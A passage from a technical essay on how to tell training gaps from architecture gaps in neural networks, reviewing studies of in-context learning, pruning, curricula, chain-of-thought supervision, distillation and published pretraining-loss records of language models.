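| Tasks in the pool | Course of training | Final behaviour |
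|---|---|---|
| fewer than 16 | directly, or nearly so, to memorising | memorising |
| 16 to 128 | towards ridge regression, then away | memorising |
| 182 and 256 | towards ridge regression, then partly away | in between |
| 362 or more | to ridge regression | ridge regression |

For networks trained on 16 to 128 tasks, the loss on new tasks first falls and then rises again, while the loss on the training distribution keeps falling. The rise is therefore not a sign that training went wrong, although it may look like one to someone who wanted a general regression algorithm. Networks trained on 362 or more tasks are better candidates for a training gap, because they do well on new tasks but don't reach the lower loss that memorising would give. Lack of space seems an unlikely reason, since storing 362 tasks takes 2,896 numbers, about a thousandth of the number of weights in the network. But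 the network would also have to compare each prompt with all the stored tasks, which may be harder than storing them.

### Loss against complexity

Carroll and colleagues explain the detour through ridge regression as a trade-off between loss and complexity that changes during training. They borrow the idea from a theory of Bayesian inference in which a solution with loss ℓ and complexity λ has, after n examples, a cost of about

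nℓ + λ log n

The inference favours the solution with the lower cost. The complexity λ, called the local learning coefficient, is a kind of effective parameter count. It is smaller when more of the nearby weights perform about equally well, which connects it to the volume account in the previous section.

The weight on loss grows in proportion to n, the number of training examples, while the weight on complexity grows only with log n, so the data can favour a simple solution early and a more accurate one later. If memorising has a loss lower by 0.01 and a complexity higher by 20, the data start to favour it after about 20,000 examples. A larger pool makes memorising more complex and reduces its advantage in loss. If its loss is lower by only 0.001 and its complexity is higher by 40, the change comes after about 530,000 examples.

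The measurements partly support this. The difference in loss between the two formulas shrank as the pool grew. The estimated complexity of the memorising networks rose with the pool and passed that of ridge regression at about the point the detour began. But the estimate stopped rising once the pool exceeded 32 tasks, which the account doesn't predict. The account also implies that networks must always move away from ridge regression eventually, but those trained on 362 tasks or more never did. Carroll and colleagues leave open whether the cause is limited capacity, too little training or a real difference between gradient descent and Bayesian inference.

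Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned a similar idea into numerical predictions. They use rational analysis, an approach from cognitive science that explains behaviour as the best response to the data under stated constraints. They treat a transformer's output as a weighted average of the two predictors. After N training steps, the logarithm of the odds in favour of memorising is

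γ·N^(1−α)·ΔL − C

where ΔL is memorising's advantage in loss and C is its extra complexity. To estimate C, they compress the code and data that each predictor needs, and raise the compressed sizes to a fitted power β. The constants α, β and γ are the only ones they fit.

The predicted switch occurs when the odds are even. If α were 0.5, the time of the switch would be (C/(γΔL))², so doubling the extra complexity would quadruple it. Wurgaft and colleagues did find that the time grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks, although the last two switches they observed departed from the predicted curve.

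In regression, the formula explained on average 97% of the variance in the transformers' predictions. It agreed with 92% of their answers in a classification task, and in a task about drawing balls from urns the rank correlation was 0.97. These averages cover 72 combinations of settings, including numbers of tasks and training steps that weren't used for fitting. Carroll and colleagues predict only the order of events and the direction of the trends, but they measure complexity in the network itself. The formula uses compressed code instead, which is a rough substitute for how complex a program is for a transformer to implement. Its fitted constants also change with the network. Wider networks have a smaller β and memorise more.

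Wurgaft and colleagues argue that learning ridge regression can count as Bayes-optimal if the learner has a prior preference for simple programs. Bounded optimality is a different standard because it doesn't penalise complexity. If the architecture can run a memorising program with a lower expected loss, a network that keeps using ridge regression has a training gap, even if a preference for simplicity explains its behaviour well.

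### What the number of tasks doesn't capture

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found two thresholds that help separate training gaps from architecture gaps. They trained two-layer transformers to predict sequences from a pool of K Markov chains with ten states each. One threshold is about 94 chains, below which the networks memorised without first learning the general method based on pairs of neighbouring states. This threshold depends on whether the networks learn the general method or memorise faster during training. Slowing the learning of the general method, without changing the architecture, roughly doubled the threshold.

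With between 94 and about 7,000 chains, the networks learned the general method first and memorised later. A network whose training stops between these two stages has a training gap that longer training would close. The extra time needed grows as 1/(7,000 − K)², where K is the number of chains, so it becomes very long near the upper threshold. By this formula, 6,300 chains need 25 times as much extra time as 3,500.

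Gibson and colleagues expect that networks trained on more than 7,000 chains will never memorise them, because they can't store and retrieve that many. If so, the remaining loss is an architecture gap. However, the 7,000 figure comes from extrapolating a fitted curve, and they note that the loss was still slowly falling, so later memorising is hard to rule out.

*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) reproduces part of this pattern in theory. The training loss falls regardless of the number of tasks, but the test loss rises when there are few tasks and falls when there are many. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) models text topics, and the general solution also appears first once there are enough of them. The more topics there are, the longer it lasts before it is replaced.

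The number of tasks may not be what matters most, though. In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, Turnbull and Simon (2026) write the memorising predictor as a sum of polynomials of increasing complexity in the prompt. Together, the terms up to degree three are approximately ridge regression, while the higher terms depend on finer statistics of the task pool, such as its skewness. A learner that picks up simple terms first will therefore generalise on the way to memorising, so on this account generalisation is just underfitting. Turnbull and Simon derive this account for kernel methods, which learn only how to weight a fixed set of features.

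Turnbull and Simon tested this by training 12-layer transformers on pools of 256 tasks. The pools had the same average and the same variance in all directions, but differed in kurtosis, a measure of how common extreme values are. Networks trained on an ordinary random pool gradually shifted from generalising to memorising. Those trained on a pool with 30% of the usual excess kurtosis began memorising later, and those trained on a pool with none kept generalising throughout training. This difference is hard to explain if complexity is measured by compression, since the tasks in the last two pools should compress to about the same size. Turnbull and Simon also report that differences in how well the memorising predictors performed across pools were too small to explain the delay.

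"Task diversity" can also mean the number of families that tasks come from. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, model a family as a set of directions in which the coefficients can vary. They show that training one layer of linear attention on families that share some directions shortens the early plateau in the loss. At the global minimum, the layer can handle any task that combines directions from the training families, including combinations it never saw. It fails on tasks outside those directions, with an error that depends on the angle between the task and the training directions. A layer can fail in this way and still have a training gap of zero.

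### Scoring both programs

As with hand-built networks, the check compares the trained network with a second network that runs the intended algorithm, here using the training loss on fresh samples from the training distribution. The second network can be built by hand or trained on different data. Failing to find the intended algorithm is a training gap only if that algorithm has the lower expected loss. If the losses are equal, the training data don't favour either program.

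A formula can't replace the second network. In regression, the memorising formula gives the Bayes loss, which the architecture may not be able to reach, so comparing a network with this formula gives only an upper limit on the network's training gap. A lower limit for the networks with 362 tasks would require actual weights that memorise the pool.

For connectivity, suitable weights already exist. The transformer trained on restricted graphs and the one trained on unrestricted graphs could both be scored on the unrestricted graphs. The result is hard to predict. Suppose the first has an average loss of 0.001 on most pairs but gives connected pairs beyond its reach a 0.001 probability of being connected, for a loss of 6.9 each. If the second has an average loss of 0.01 over all pairs, it has the lower average loss once more than 0.13% of pairs are beyond the first's reach. That is about the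 largest share the 20-node graphs could contain. A thousand graphs would contain at most about 250 such pairs, so a reliable comparison needs many thousands of graphs.

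## Changing the training while keeping the architecture

A different training procedure may find a better program than the original run. If the architecture is the same, the original network's training gap is at least as large as the improvement, just as it is when the better network is built by hand.

The new run can use any training method, including one that needs extra labels, a larger network or ten times the computing time. But both programs must run on the same machine, with the same connections, numerical precision and number of passes per answer. Both losses must also be measured on the same data distribution, so a network trained on easier data must still be tested on the original data.

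### Training a wide network and pruning it

In the Game of Life experiments, widening the network didn't close the narrow one's training gap, but pruning a wide network can. Pruning removes weights or whole units from a trained network, and what remains is a program for a smaller architecture. If a network of that smaller shape does worse when trained directly, the difference is a lower bound on its training gap. The removed units helped to find the weights but aren't part of the final machine. (The one-unit example worked this way too, since several trained units could merge into one.)

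Ye, Gong and colleagues (2020), in *Good Subnetworks Provably Exist*, analysed this for networks with one hidden layer whose output is the average of their units. Their method starts with an empty network and repeatedly adds whichever unit of a large trained network lowers the loss most, with repeats allowed. If the large network is big enough that some weighted average of its units fits the training data, even after small changes to the labels, the selected network's loss with n units is at most proportional to 1/n². For n units trained directly by gradient flow, the known bound is proportional to 1/n, plus a term that is usually small.

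Comparing two upper bounds can't prove that direct training is worse, because its true loss could be well below its bound. But in a simulation that selected units from a network of 1,000, the measured losses followed both rates. *Greedy Optimization Provably Wins the Lottery* (2020) extends the comparison to networks with two hidden layers and also favours pruning. The 1/n² result of Ye, Gong and colleagues also holds when the large network is untrained, so choosing among enough random units can replace adjusting their weights.

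### Winning tickets

Pruning individual weights leaves a sparse network with an irregular pattern of connections. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, asked whether such a network could learn by itself. They trained a network, removed its smallest weights, reset the rest to their initial values and trained again. They usually repeated this over many rounds, removing about a fifth of the remaining weights each time. If the resulting sparse network matched the full one, they called it a winning ticket.

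On handwritten digits, a ticket with 21% of the original 266,000 weights reached its lowest validation loss 38% sooner than the full network. A ticket with 13.5% of the weights beat the full network's test accuracy by more than 0.3 percentage points, but this advantage disappeared at 3.6%. The gains were larger for a convolutional network with 4.3 million weights that classified small photographs. Its best ticket kept 4.6% of the weights and improved test accuracy by 3.4 points.

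These results bound two different training gaps. The full architecture can run the ticket's program by setting all the other weights to zero, so the full photograph network had a gap of at least about 3.4 points in accuracy. The true figure may be slightly lower, because 3.4 is the best result over many pruning levels. Both networks eventually classified all their training images correctly, so the full network's problem was generalising, not fitting the sample.

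The other bound is on the sparse architecture's training gap. Frankle and Carbin kept the ticket's connections but drew new random starting weights. With 21% of its weights remaining, the redrawn digit network took 2.5 times as long as the ticket to reach its lowest validation loss and was half a point less accurate. Since the two networks had identical connections, the redrawn network's training gap was at least half a point.

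Later work found that the advantage depends heavily on the training settings. *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning* (2018) compared pruned networks, after further training, with networks of the same shape trained from random weights. When pruning removed whole filters (groups of weights that detect one pattern), direct training usually did at least as well if it made enough passes through the data, so pruning gives no bound in such cases. For one pruned version of ResNet-34, an image classifier, direct training reached 73.0% accuracy on the ImageNet photographs, compared with 72.6% for the pruned network. Winning tickets beat random starting weights only at a low learning rate, which gave lower accuracy than the usual rate.

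The same paper reports an exception on ImageNet when pruning removed individual weights. A ResNet-50 with 60% of its convolutional weights removed reached 76.1% accuracy after further training, but 74.9% when trained from random weights for the longer period. This suggests a training gap of at least 1.2 points. *Dynamical Isometry* (2021) also disputes the result for filter pruning, reporting that pruned networks outperform those trained from random weights when their further training uses a suitable learning-rate schedule.

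*Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) found that getting successful sparse networks from large networks requires resetting the weights to their values from early in training, not to their starting values. So the useful weights came partly from training the full network, not just from random initialization.

In *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for why a ticket's connections usually fail with new starting weights. Hidden units have no fixed order, so unit 5 in one network may do the job of unit 12 in another, and a pattern of connections from one may remove the wrong weights in the other. They trained both full networks, matched units that responded similarly, and reordered the connections to fit. This improved accuracy on several image tasks, most of all in very sparse networks.

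Reordering the hidden units doesn't change which functions a sparse network can compute, so the improvement is a lower bound on the training gap of the network with unmatched connections. But closing the gap this way takes a lot of compute, because the method trains a second full network just to find the match. The method also works poorly unless sparse training restarts from an early checkpoint of that second network.

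### Adding easier examples

Changing the data can help when the gradient on the original task carries almost no information. Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, studied a task in which this happens even though a small network can solve it exactly. It uses *permutations*, rules that rearrange N items. There are k hidden permutations π₁ to π_k, which the network must learn, and k more, σ₁ to σ_k, which are different in every input. Given an item x, the network applies them in turn:

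answer = σ_k(π_k( … σ₁(π₁(x)) … ))

Suppose k is 2 and x is item 1. If π₁ maps 1 to 3, σ₁ maps 3 to 2, π₂ maps 2 to itself and σ₂ maps 2 to 1, the answer is 1. The task resembles answering a question that requires both given and remembered facts. Suppose we are told that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday. To work out when John plays, we also have to remember that quarterback is a football position.

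A transformer with log₂ k + 1 layers can solve the task. The first layer applies each pair π_i and σ_i, and each later layer doubles the distance covered by joining two paths of equal length. For k = 16, five layers are enough and L_BO is zero.

About Nk examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, contain enough information to identify the hidden permutations. But Wang and colleagues proved that a statistical-query learner, which works only with averages, needs either a number of queries or a precision exponential in k if it sees only full-length examples. Much as with parity, a partly correct solution has almost no correlation with the right answer, so the averages don't show which parts are correct.

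Training on shorter examples first removes this obstacle. In the proof, training starts with one pair of permutations, then moves to two, four and so on up to k. Once a layer has learned paths of one length, joining two of them produces a clear signal for the next layer. The number of examples needed grows only as k⁴N⁶, ignoring logarithmic factors. This bound is still about a billion for k = 16 and N = 5, so the guarantee is loose.

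The order is not essential. Wang and colleagues proved a similar result for training on all lengths at once. Until a layer learns something, it spreads its attention evenly and passes no useful signal to later layers, so the layers learn one after another even when the data are mixed. Both proofs fix the value tables in advance to match the known solution, which makes the search easier than in an ordinary transformer.

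They also trained a standard transformer with Adam on the task with k = 4. It failed when it saw only full-length examples, but learned the task from a mixture of lengths 1, 2 and 4. The architecture was the same in both runs, so the failed run had a training gap. The perfect program for full-length examples can also be perfect on the shorter ones, so adding them need not change which program is best, whereas restricting the data in the graph experiments did.

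However, the easier examples contain extra information. Someone who has only full-length questions and answers can't necessarily make shorter ones, because the answers to shorter questions depend on the hidden permutations, whereas anyone can make simple multiplication examples. In *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers* (2024), a transformer that was deeper than the baseline and wrote its answers in reverse order got 8.7% of multi-digit products right. Increasing the proportion of simple examples, with no further change to depth or digit order, raised this to 99.9%. So at least 91 percentage points of the earlier failure were a training gap. MicroAdder's carry-heavy examples helped for a different reason, since they supplied cases that were rare in the ordinary data.

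### Supervising the intermediate steps

Another way to strengthen the signal is to show the network correct intermediate results. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) does this for the parity of k secret bits out of d. The calculation is split into a tree, where the network finds the parities of pairs of bits, then pairs up those results until one answer is left. For k = 32, this takes 31 pairwise steps.

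The one-layer transformer writes each result as a new token. If the bits are represented as 1 and −1, the parity of two bits is their product. Attention averages the two numbers, and a fixed function turns the average into the product by mapping 1 and −1 to 1, and 0 to −1. The network only has to learn which two earlier tokens to use at each step.

With the correct intermediate results in the training data, that choice is easy to learn, because the product of a result and the two numbers it came from is always 1, while its product with any other pair averages zero. The gradient for the right positions is of order 1/d², about 1/4,000 for 64 bits. Without intermediate results, the signal for a random 32-bit parity on 64 bits is typically below a billionth of G, the overall size of the slopes. Kim and Suzuki proved that a single gradient step is enough to learn any such parity if training also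 uses *teacher forcing*, where the network receives the correct earlier results at every step instead of its own.

They also proved that training can work without teacher forcing, in log₂ k gradient steps. The network then has to build on its own early results, most of which are wrong at first. A filter prevents these errors from spreading by blocking each level of the tree until the level below it produces informative results. The filter is added to the network, so this version has a different architecture.

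Writing out results also gives the network more computation per question, so comparing it with a network that answers in a single pass would mix an architecture gap with a training gap.

An experiment by Kim and Suzuki separates the effect of training from the effect of the amount of computation. For k = 32 and d = 64, they trained a network that ran all 31 steps but received only the final label. Its loss stayed at 0.5, the same as for always answering zero. The network trained with teacher forcing also ran 31 steps when tested, and its loss fell to nearly zero. Both networks used the same amount of computation, so the training gap accounted for almost all of the first network's loss. Training with intermediate labels but without teacher forcing or the filter never improved the final answer, because errors accumulated.

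Training can also include intermediate steps that are removed before it ends. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, tested this on products of two four-digit numbers, using a transformer with two layers and four attention heads. They started with training examples that included the full written working. After every epoch, they removed some of the working, starting from the left, until only the question and the answer remained. The finished network got every test product right, while the same architecture trained only on questions and answers got fewer than 1% right. Neither network writes any working at run time, so the training gap was at least 99 percentage points.

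The difficult part is carrying information across many digits. To multiply 12 by 34, one can work from the right and keep a running sum for each place:

| Place | Products of digits | Carry in | Running sum | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ones | 2×4 = 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| tens | 2×3 + 1×4 = 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| hundreds | 1×3 = 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

In four-digit multiplication, each middle digit of the answer combines up to four products of single digits with a carry that depends on all the lower places. With standard training, the network learned the two lowest digits and the highest one quickly, then the third-lowest, but never the four in between. A network with 12 layers and 8 heads failed in the same way.

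Bai and colleagues found that the successful network's first layer picks out pairs of digits and stores information about their products at earlier positions, where the second layer retrieves it. They could also read the running sum from this network's internal numbers far more accurately than from those of the failed network. So they trained another network without written working but with an extra loss for predicting the running sum, and it reached 99% accuracy. The predictor is needed only during training, so the architecture that produces the answer is again unchanged.

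They describe the original failure as a local optimum because the loss stopped falling. A saddle point or a very flat region could also stall the loss, and the lower bound on the training gap doesn't depend on which of these caused the failure. Distillation, which trains a network on another model's outputs, can also add information to training without changing the final machine.

### Changing the starting weights

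Sometimes changing the starting weights is enough, without changing the data or labels. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning High-Degree Parities*, studied the parity of all d input bits in a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units. If every starting weight in that layer is randomly 1 or −1, gradient descent can learn the function perfectly. With normally distributed starting weights, they proved that noisy gradient descent does essentially no better than guessing unless the number of steps or units grows exponentially with d. Both results hold for the same architecture and the simplified loss that Shoshani and Shamir also used.

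The ±1 starting weights work because flipping any input bit changes a unit's weighted sum by 2. The sum therefore determines the parity, up to a sign that depends on the unit's weights. They always produce the equally weighted boundaries that normal weights almost never produce.

In the simplest version of the proof, only the output weights change, and they start at zero. Let Δ be the average product of the parity and the output of a unit whose weights are all 1. For any other unit with ±1 weights, the average is Δ times the product of its weights. One gradient step sets each output weight in proportion to this number. Averaged over the random units, the network's output is then proportional to

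Δ² × parity(x)

so it has the right sign for every input. For 50 bits and no biases, Δ is about 0.057 in size. That is small next to the outputs of single units, so the network needs many of them for the average to be reliable. The proof asks for a number of order d⁴, or d² if the activation function has an upper limit.

This is a special case. The proof extends to parities that leave out a fixed number of bits, but Abbe and Sandon's symmetry argument still applies when both the number of included bits and the number left out grow with d. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues proved that networks still learn when normal noise with a standard deviation of order 1/d is added to the starting weights, but not when the noise is above some constant size. In experiments, networks with three hidden layers still learned something on 50-bit inputs with noise of 0.1 or 0.2, but not on longer inputs. Setting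 some of the ±1 starting weights to zero, or drawing the starting weights from −2, −1, 1 and 2, made training fail.

They also propose comparing starting distributions before training by measuring how much the gradients for true labels differ from those for coin-flip labels, as in the earlier test for a weak signal. This difference seems to shrink only polynomially with input length for ±1 weights, but it shrinks much faster for normally distributed weights. A larger difference doesn't guarantee that training will succeed, but a tiny one is a good reason to try other starting weights.

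### Changing the optimiser

The optimiser can also affect the final loss. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (Do, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compares Adam with Muon on networks that each draw one picture by taking a pixel's position and returning its colour. Muon uses a repeated calculation called Newton–Schulz to give each layer's update roughly equal strength in many directions. On a picture of a skull, Muon reached a lower final loss than Adam with the same architecture, and 20 rounds of the calculation per update gave a lower loss than 5.

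The training data cover every pixel in the grid, so the training loss is also the population loss. The improvement is therefore a lower bound on Adam's training gap, which may well be larger. The picture came from Picbreeder, a website where people chose their favourite images while an evolutionary algorithm altered the networks that drew them. The original network can be rewritten as a dense one, so a perfect program is known for a suitable architecture, but Do and colleagues report that the optimisers never reached it.

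The extra rounds also take more computation per update, so some of their advantage might disappear at equal computing time. Muon still left a large training gap on the Lorenz task, so beating Adam doesn't mean that it finds the best program.

Do and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether networks build a picture from reusable parts. They tested this by changing one weight at a time and using a vision model to check whether the picture still showed the same thing. After pruning, the networks trained with Muon did better on this test than those trained with Adam. Reusable parts may make a program easier to understand or modify, but they don't count toward bounded optimality.

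### What an improvement proves

| Change in training | Obstacle it addresses | Did the machine change? | What a lower loss on the original task proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train wide, then prune whole units | Narrow networks often start badly | No, if the comparison is with a directly trained network of the pruned shape | The directly trained network had a training gap |
| Prune single weights and retrain | Poor starting weights or poor generalisation | Compared with the full network, yes, but the full network can run the same program | The full network had a training gap, and so did any worse network with the same sparse connections |
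| Add easier examples | Weak gradient on hard examples | No | Training on the original data left a gap |
| Use intermediate steps only during training | Weak gradient, or information spread over many positions | No | Training on final answers left a gap |
| Write out steps at run time | Too little computation per answer | Yes | Nothing about the single-pass network's training gap |
| Choose different starting weights | Weak gradient at the usual start | No | The usual start left a gap |
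| Choose a different optimiser | Slow or stalled progress | No | The old optimiser left a gap at its training budget |

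## Judging large language models

Nobody knows the bounded-optimal program for a large language model, and nobody can build a perfect one by hand. A tester can only search for weights that give the same architecture a lower loss. Finding such weights proves a training gap. If nobody finds any, the model may be optimal, or the search may have been poor.

One way to find better weights is *distillation*, which trains one network (the student) to imitate the outputs of another (the teacher). The teacher can be far larger, because only the student's architecture matters for the comparison.

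### Shallow networks that learned by imitation

Ba and Caruana (2013), in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, used distillation to find out why deep networks did better than shallow ones. Their main task was to recognise phonemes, the units of speech sound, in TIMIT, a standard set of recordings. They trained nine convolutional networks and averaged their scores for each possible answer. They then trained networks with a single hidden layer to reproduce the averaged scores instead of the original labels.

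| Network | Training target | Parameters | Phoneme error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, 8,000 units | labels | 12 million | 23.1% |
| One hidden layer, 8,000 units | teacher's scores | 12 million | 21.6% |
| Three hidden layers, 2,000 units each | labels | 12 million | 21.9% |
| One hidden layer, 400,000 units | labels | 180 million | 23.6% |
| One hidden layer, 400,000 units | teacher's scores | 180 million | 20.0% |

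The two networks with 400,000 units have the same architecture, so the one that learned from labels had a training gap of at least 3.6 points. The exact figure is uncertain because the test recordings came from only 24 speakers. The smaller student had an extra narrow layer with no activation function. Multiplying that layer's weights into the next layer's gives a program the plain network can run, so the plain network had a gap of at least 1.5 points.

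The students were given no new recordings, but the teacher's scores contain more information than the labels. If a teacher gives three phonemes the scores 10, 20 and 30, softmax gives the third a probability of 99.995%. The label identifies only the third phoneme, and the probabilities barely show that the second was a much closer match than the first. So direct training may have failed because it optimised badly or because the labels contained too little information, and the training gap includes both effects.

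*Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?* (Urban, Geras, Caruana and colleagues, 2016) later applied the same method to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The teacher was made of 16 networks and had an accuracy of 93.8%. The students had between 1 million and 31.6 million parameters, and an automated search chose their learning rates and layer widths. No student without several convolutional layers came close to the teacher's accuracy.

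Urban and colleagues answer the question in their title with "Yes, they do", but they also point out that the shallow networks might have failed only because they weren't trained well enough. An architecture gap is a reasonable guess because their search was thorough, but unlike the training gap on TIMIT, it hasn't been measured.

### When distillation stops helping

For language models, the most systematic evidence comes from Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*. They trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. As a baseline, they fitted a formula to the loss of models trained directly on text:

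L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants. E is an estimate of L_Bayes. Suppose γ is 1, E is 1.70, the N term is 0.10 and the D term is 0.15, for a loss of 1.95. With unlimited data, the D term would vanish and the loss would fall to 1.80. If the formula holds in that limit, the model has a training gap of at least 0.15.

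The remaining 0.10 is the architecture gap plus whatever part of the training gap more data never removes. The fit is based on trained networks, so if gradient descent always missed some better program, its constants would include the shortfall, and no amount of data would reveal it. Busbridge and colleagues describe direct training on plentiful data as able to find the best solution that the model's size allows, which would make the 0.10 the architecture gap alone, but the fit can't confirm this.

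When a good teacher already exists and the student trains on a modest number of tokens, distillation gives a lower loss than direct training on the same number. This proves that the directly trained model had a training gap at that budget. With enough tokens, direct training gives the lower loss, and larger students need more tokens to reach that point.

The likely reason is that distillation trains the student to reproduce the teacher's probabilities, including the mistakes. Even a student with unlimited size and data would therefore end at the teacher's loss, a limit that doesn't apply to training on real text.

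A better teacher can also make a worse student. Beyond some point, improving the teacher raises the student's loss, an effect known as the capacity gap. Busbridge and colleagues found that it depends on how well the two models learn, not just on their sizes. One failed distillation is therefore weak evidence of anything, since a weaker teacher might have produced a better student. In some of their runs, the student even outperformed its teacher. (Their formula for the student's loss can't reproduce this, because it adds a positive amount to the teacher's loss.)

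Direct training does better than distillation if the computation used to train the teacher is counted and the teacher has no other use. Busbridge and colleagues say this should be expected, because otherwise distillation could beat direct optimisation of the loss. Their argument would hold if direct optimisation always found the lowest loss, but the test is meant to find out whether it does. Their measurements are better support than this argument. The computation used to train the teacher doesn't affect the size of the training gap.

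Distillation has revealed training gaps in language models trained on little data for their size, but not in models trained for long enough. Those models could still have gaps, because the distilled models also learned by gradient descent and may have missed the same programs.

### Models of the same size over time

Newer models often do as well as older ones several times their size. *Capability density* measures this as the number of parameters a model from a reference family would need to match a given model's benchmark scores, divided by the number the given model has. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) proposes that density grows exponentially. According to *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026), the fit used 29 open models and gave a doubling time of about 3.3 months, or a twelvefold increase per year.

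That doesn't necessarily show a rapidly closing training gap, because models of equal size can have different architectures. *Densing Law of LLMs* credits improvements in data, algorithms and architecture together. Size can also be ambiguous, because a mixture-of-experts model passes each token through only some of its weights and so has a smaller parameter count per token than in total.

The trend also doesn't hold for every ability. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested models on 1,400 factual questions that they couldn't answer by reasoning alone, such as the year an institution was founded. Across 100 open models, accuracy at a given size rose by 0.0013 a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The densing law predicts a rise of 0.0129. Li concludes that better training can compress skills such as reasoning into fewer parameters, but not facts.

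Earlier studies that Li cites put the storage capacity of transformers at 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At 2 bits, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold at most about 1.5 billion founding years, at roughly 9 bits each. Models of every generation may come close to what their architectures can hold, but these figures can't confirm it because they also come from trained networks. A weight stored in 16 bits could in principle hold more than 4. A lack of progress over several years can't show that the gap is zero either, because it only shows that attempts to find something better have failed.

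Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the effects of newer data and newer model recipes. They took one public recipe and one public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained small models on combinations of them. At the largest budget, 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, newer data cut the computation needed for a given benchmark score by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes by a factor of 3.7.

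Where the recipe and model size stayed the same but newer data led to a higher score, the model trained on older data has a training gap in benchmark accuracy. The factor of 3.7 is harder to interpret, because a recipe includes the optimiser and the starting weights as well as the architecture. The results may not carry over to large models, for which Patel and Han expect careful data selection to matter less. Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many algorithmic improvements do little in small runs and much more in large ones.

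### Better scores without a lower loss

Benchmark scores can rise while pretraining loss on text stays the same. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining and rewards the model for good answers.

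Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found the same pattern in 19 open reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026. Among models whose base versions predicted text equally well, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 6.9 points per year, about half the total rate of progress among the best open models.

If two of these models had the same architecture, the difference in their scores would be a lower bound on the earlier model's training gap, as measured by that index. But reasoning models write out long reasoning before they answer, so part of the gain may come from more computation per answer rather than better weights.

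### The 2026 record of pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Each figure is the average logarithmic loss per token, or log-perplexity, on a fixed set of code that OpenAI kept out of training. Pachocki argues that developers should track this number and use it to set shared safety standards. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a later model that produced major results in mathematics about 0.76, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token rose from 37% to 47%.

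Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, which evaluates AI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 per year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 per year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast.

The loss fell less evenly than the earlier line suggests. It dropped by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, more than it would have in three years at the fitted rate. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss then barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later.

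For any model, the loss is L_Bayes plus the architecture gap plus the training gap. L_Bayes stays the same as long as the test text does, so a fall in loss could come from either gap. Suppose L_Bayes for this code were 0.50 and GPT-4 had an architecture gap of 0.20 and a training gap of 0.21. Three invented histories would all produce the later loss of 0.76:

| What changed | Later architecture gap | Later training gap |
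|---|---|---|
| Better training, same architecture | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Larger model, equally well trained | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| Much larger model, less well trained | 0.01 | 0.25 |

In the last history, the training gap grew while the loss fell. To decide between such histories, we need to know each model's size and architecture, which we can't infer from the losses alone. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) explains that loss falls predictably as models get larger and train on more data with more computation. The record seems to contain an example, since Mowshowitz attributes GPT-4.5's good result to its larger size.

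If two of OpenAI's models shared an architecture, the earlier model's training gap would be at least as large as the drop in loss from it to the later one, however much computation each used in training. The same would be true if the later model were smaller and the earlier architecture could run the later model's program. Knowing how much computation each used would show whether the training method had improved or had only run for longer.

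In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a fairly ordinary explanation for the acceleration, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with much more computing power available. gw doesn't claim to know that this is right, but treats it as the default explanation until there is a better one. If it is right, the acceleration involved larger training runs, and probably larger models, as well as better methods.

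Some of the pattern could also come from the measurement. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for this. If a text of 1,000 tokens has a loss of 0.90 per token, and a new tokenizer splits it into 900 tokens with the same total loss, the loss per token rises to 1.00. An uncorrected change could hide progress before 2026, though it wouldn't explain the fall afterwards.

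Newer models may also train on more code, which would help them on this test in particular. Ivanov found that using ordinary web text instead of code made little difference to the trend among open models. This partly eases the concern, but OpenAI's models could differ.

Anthropic published its own curve in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The loss also falls over time, and the same limits on interpretation apply.

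### Claims about a deployed model

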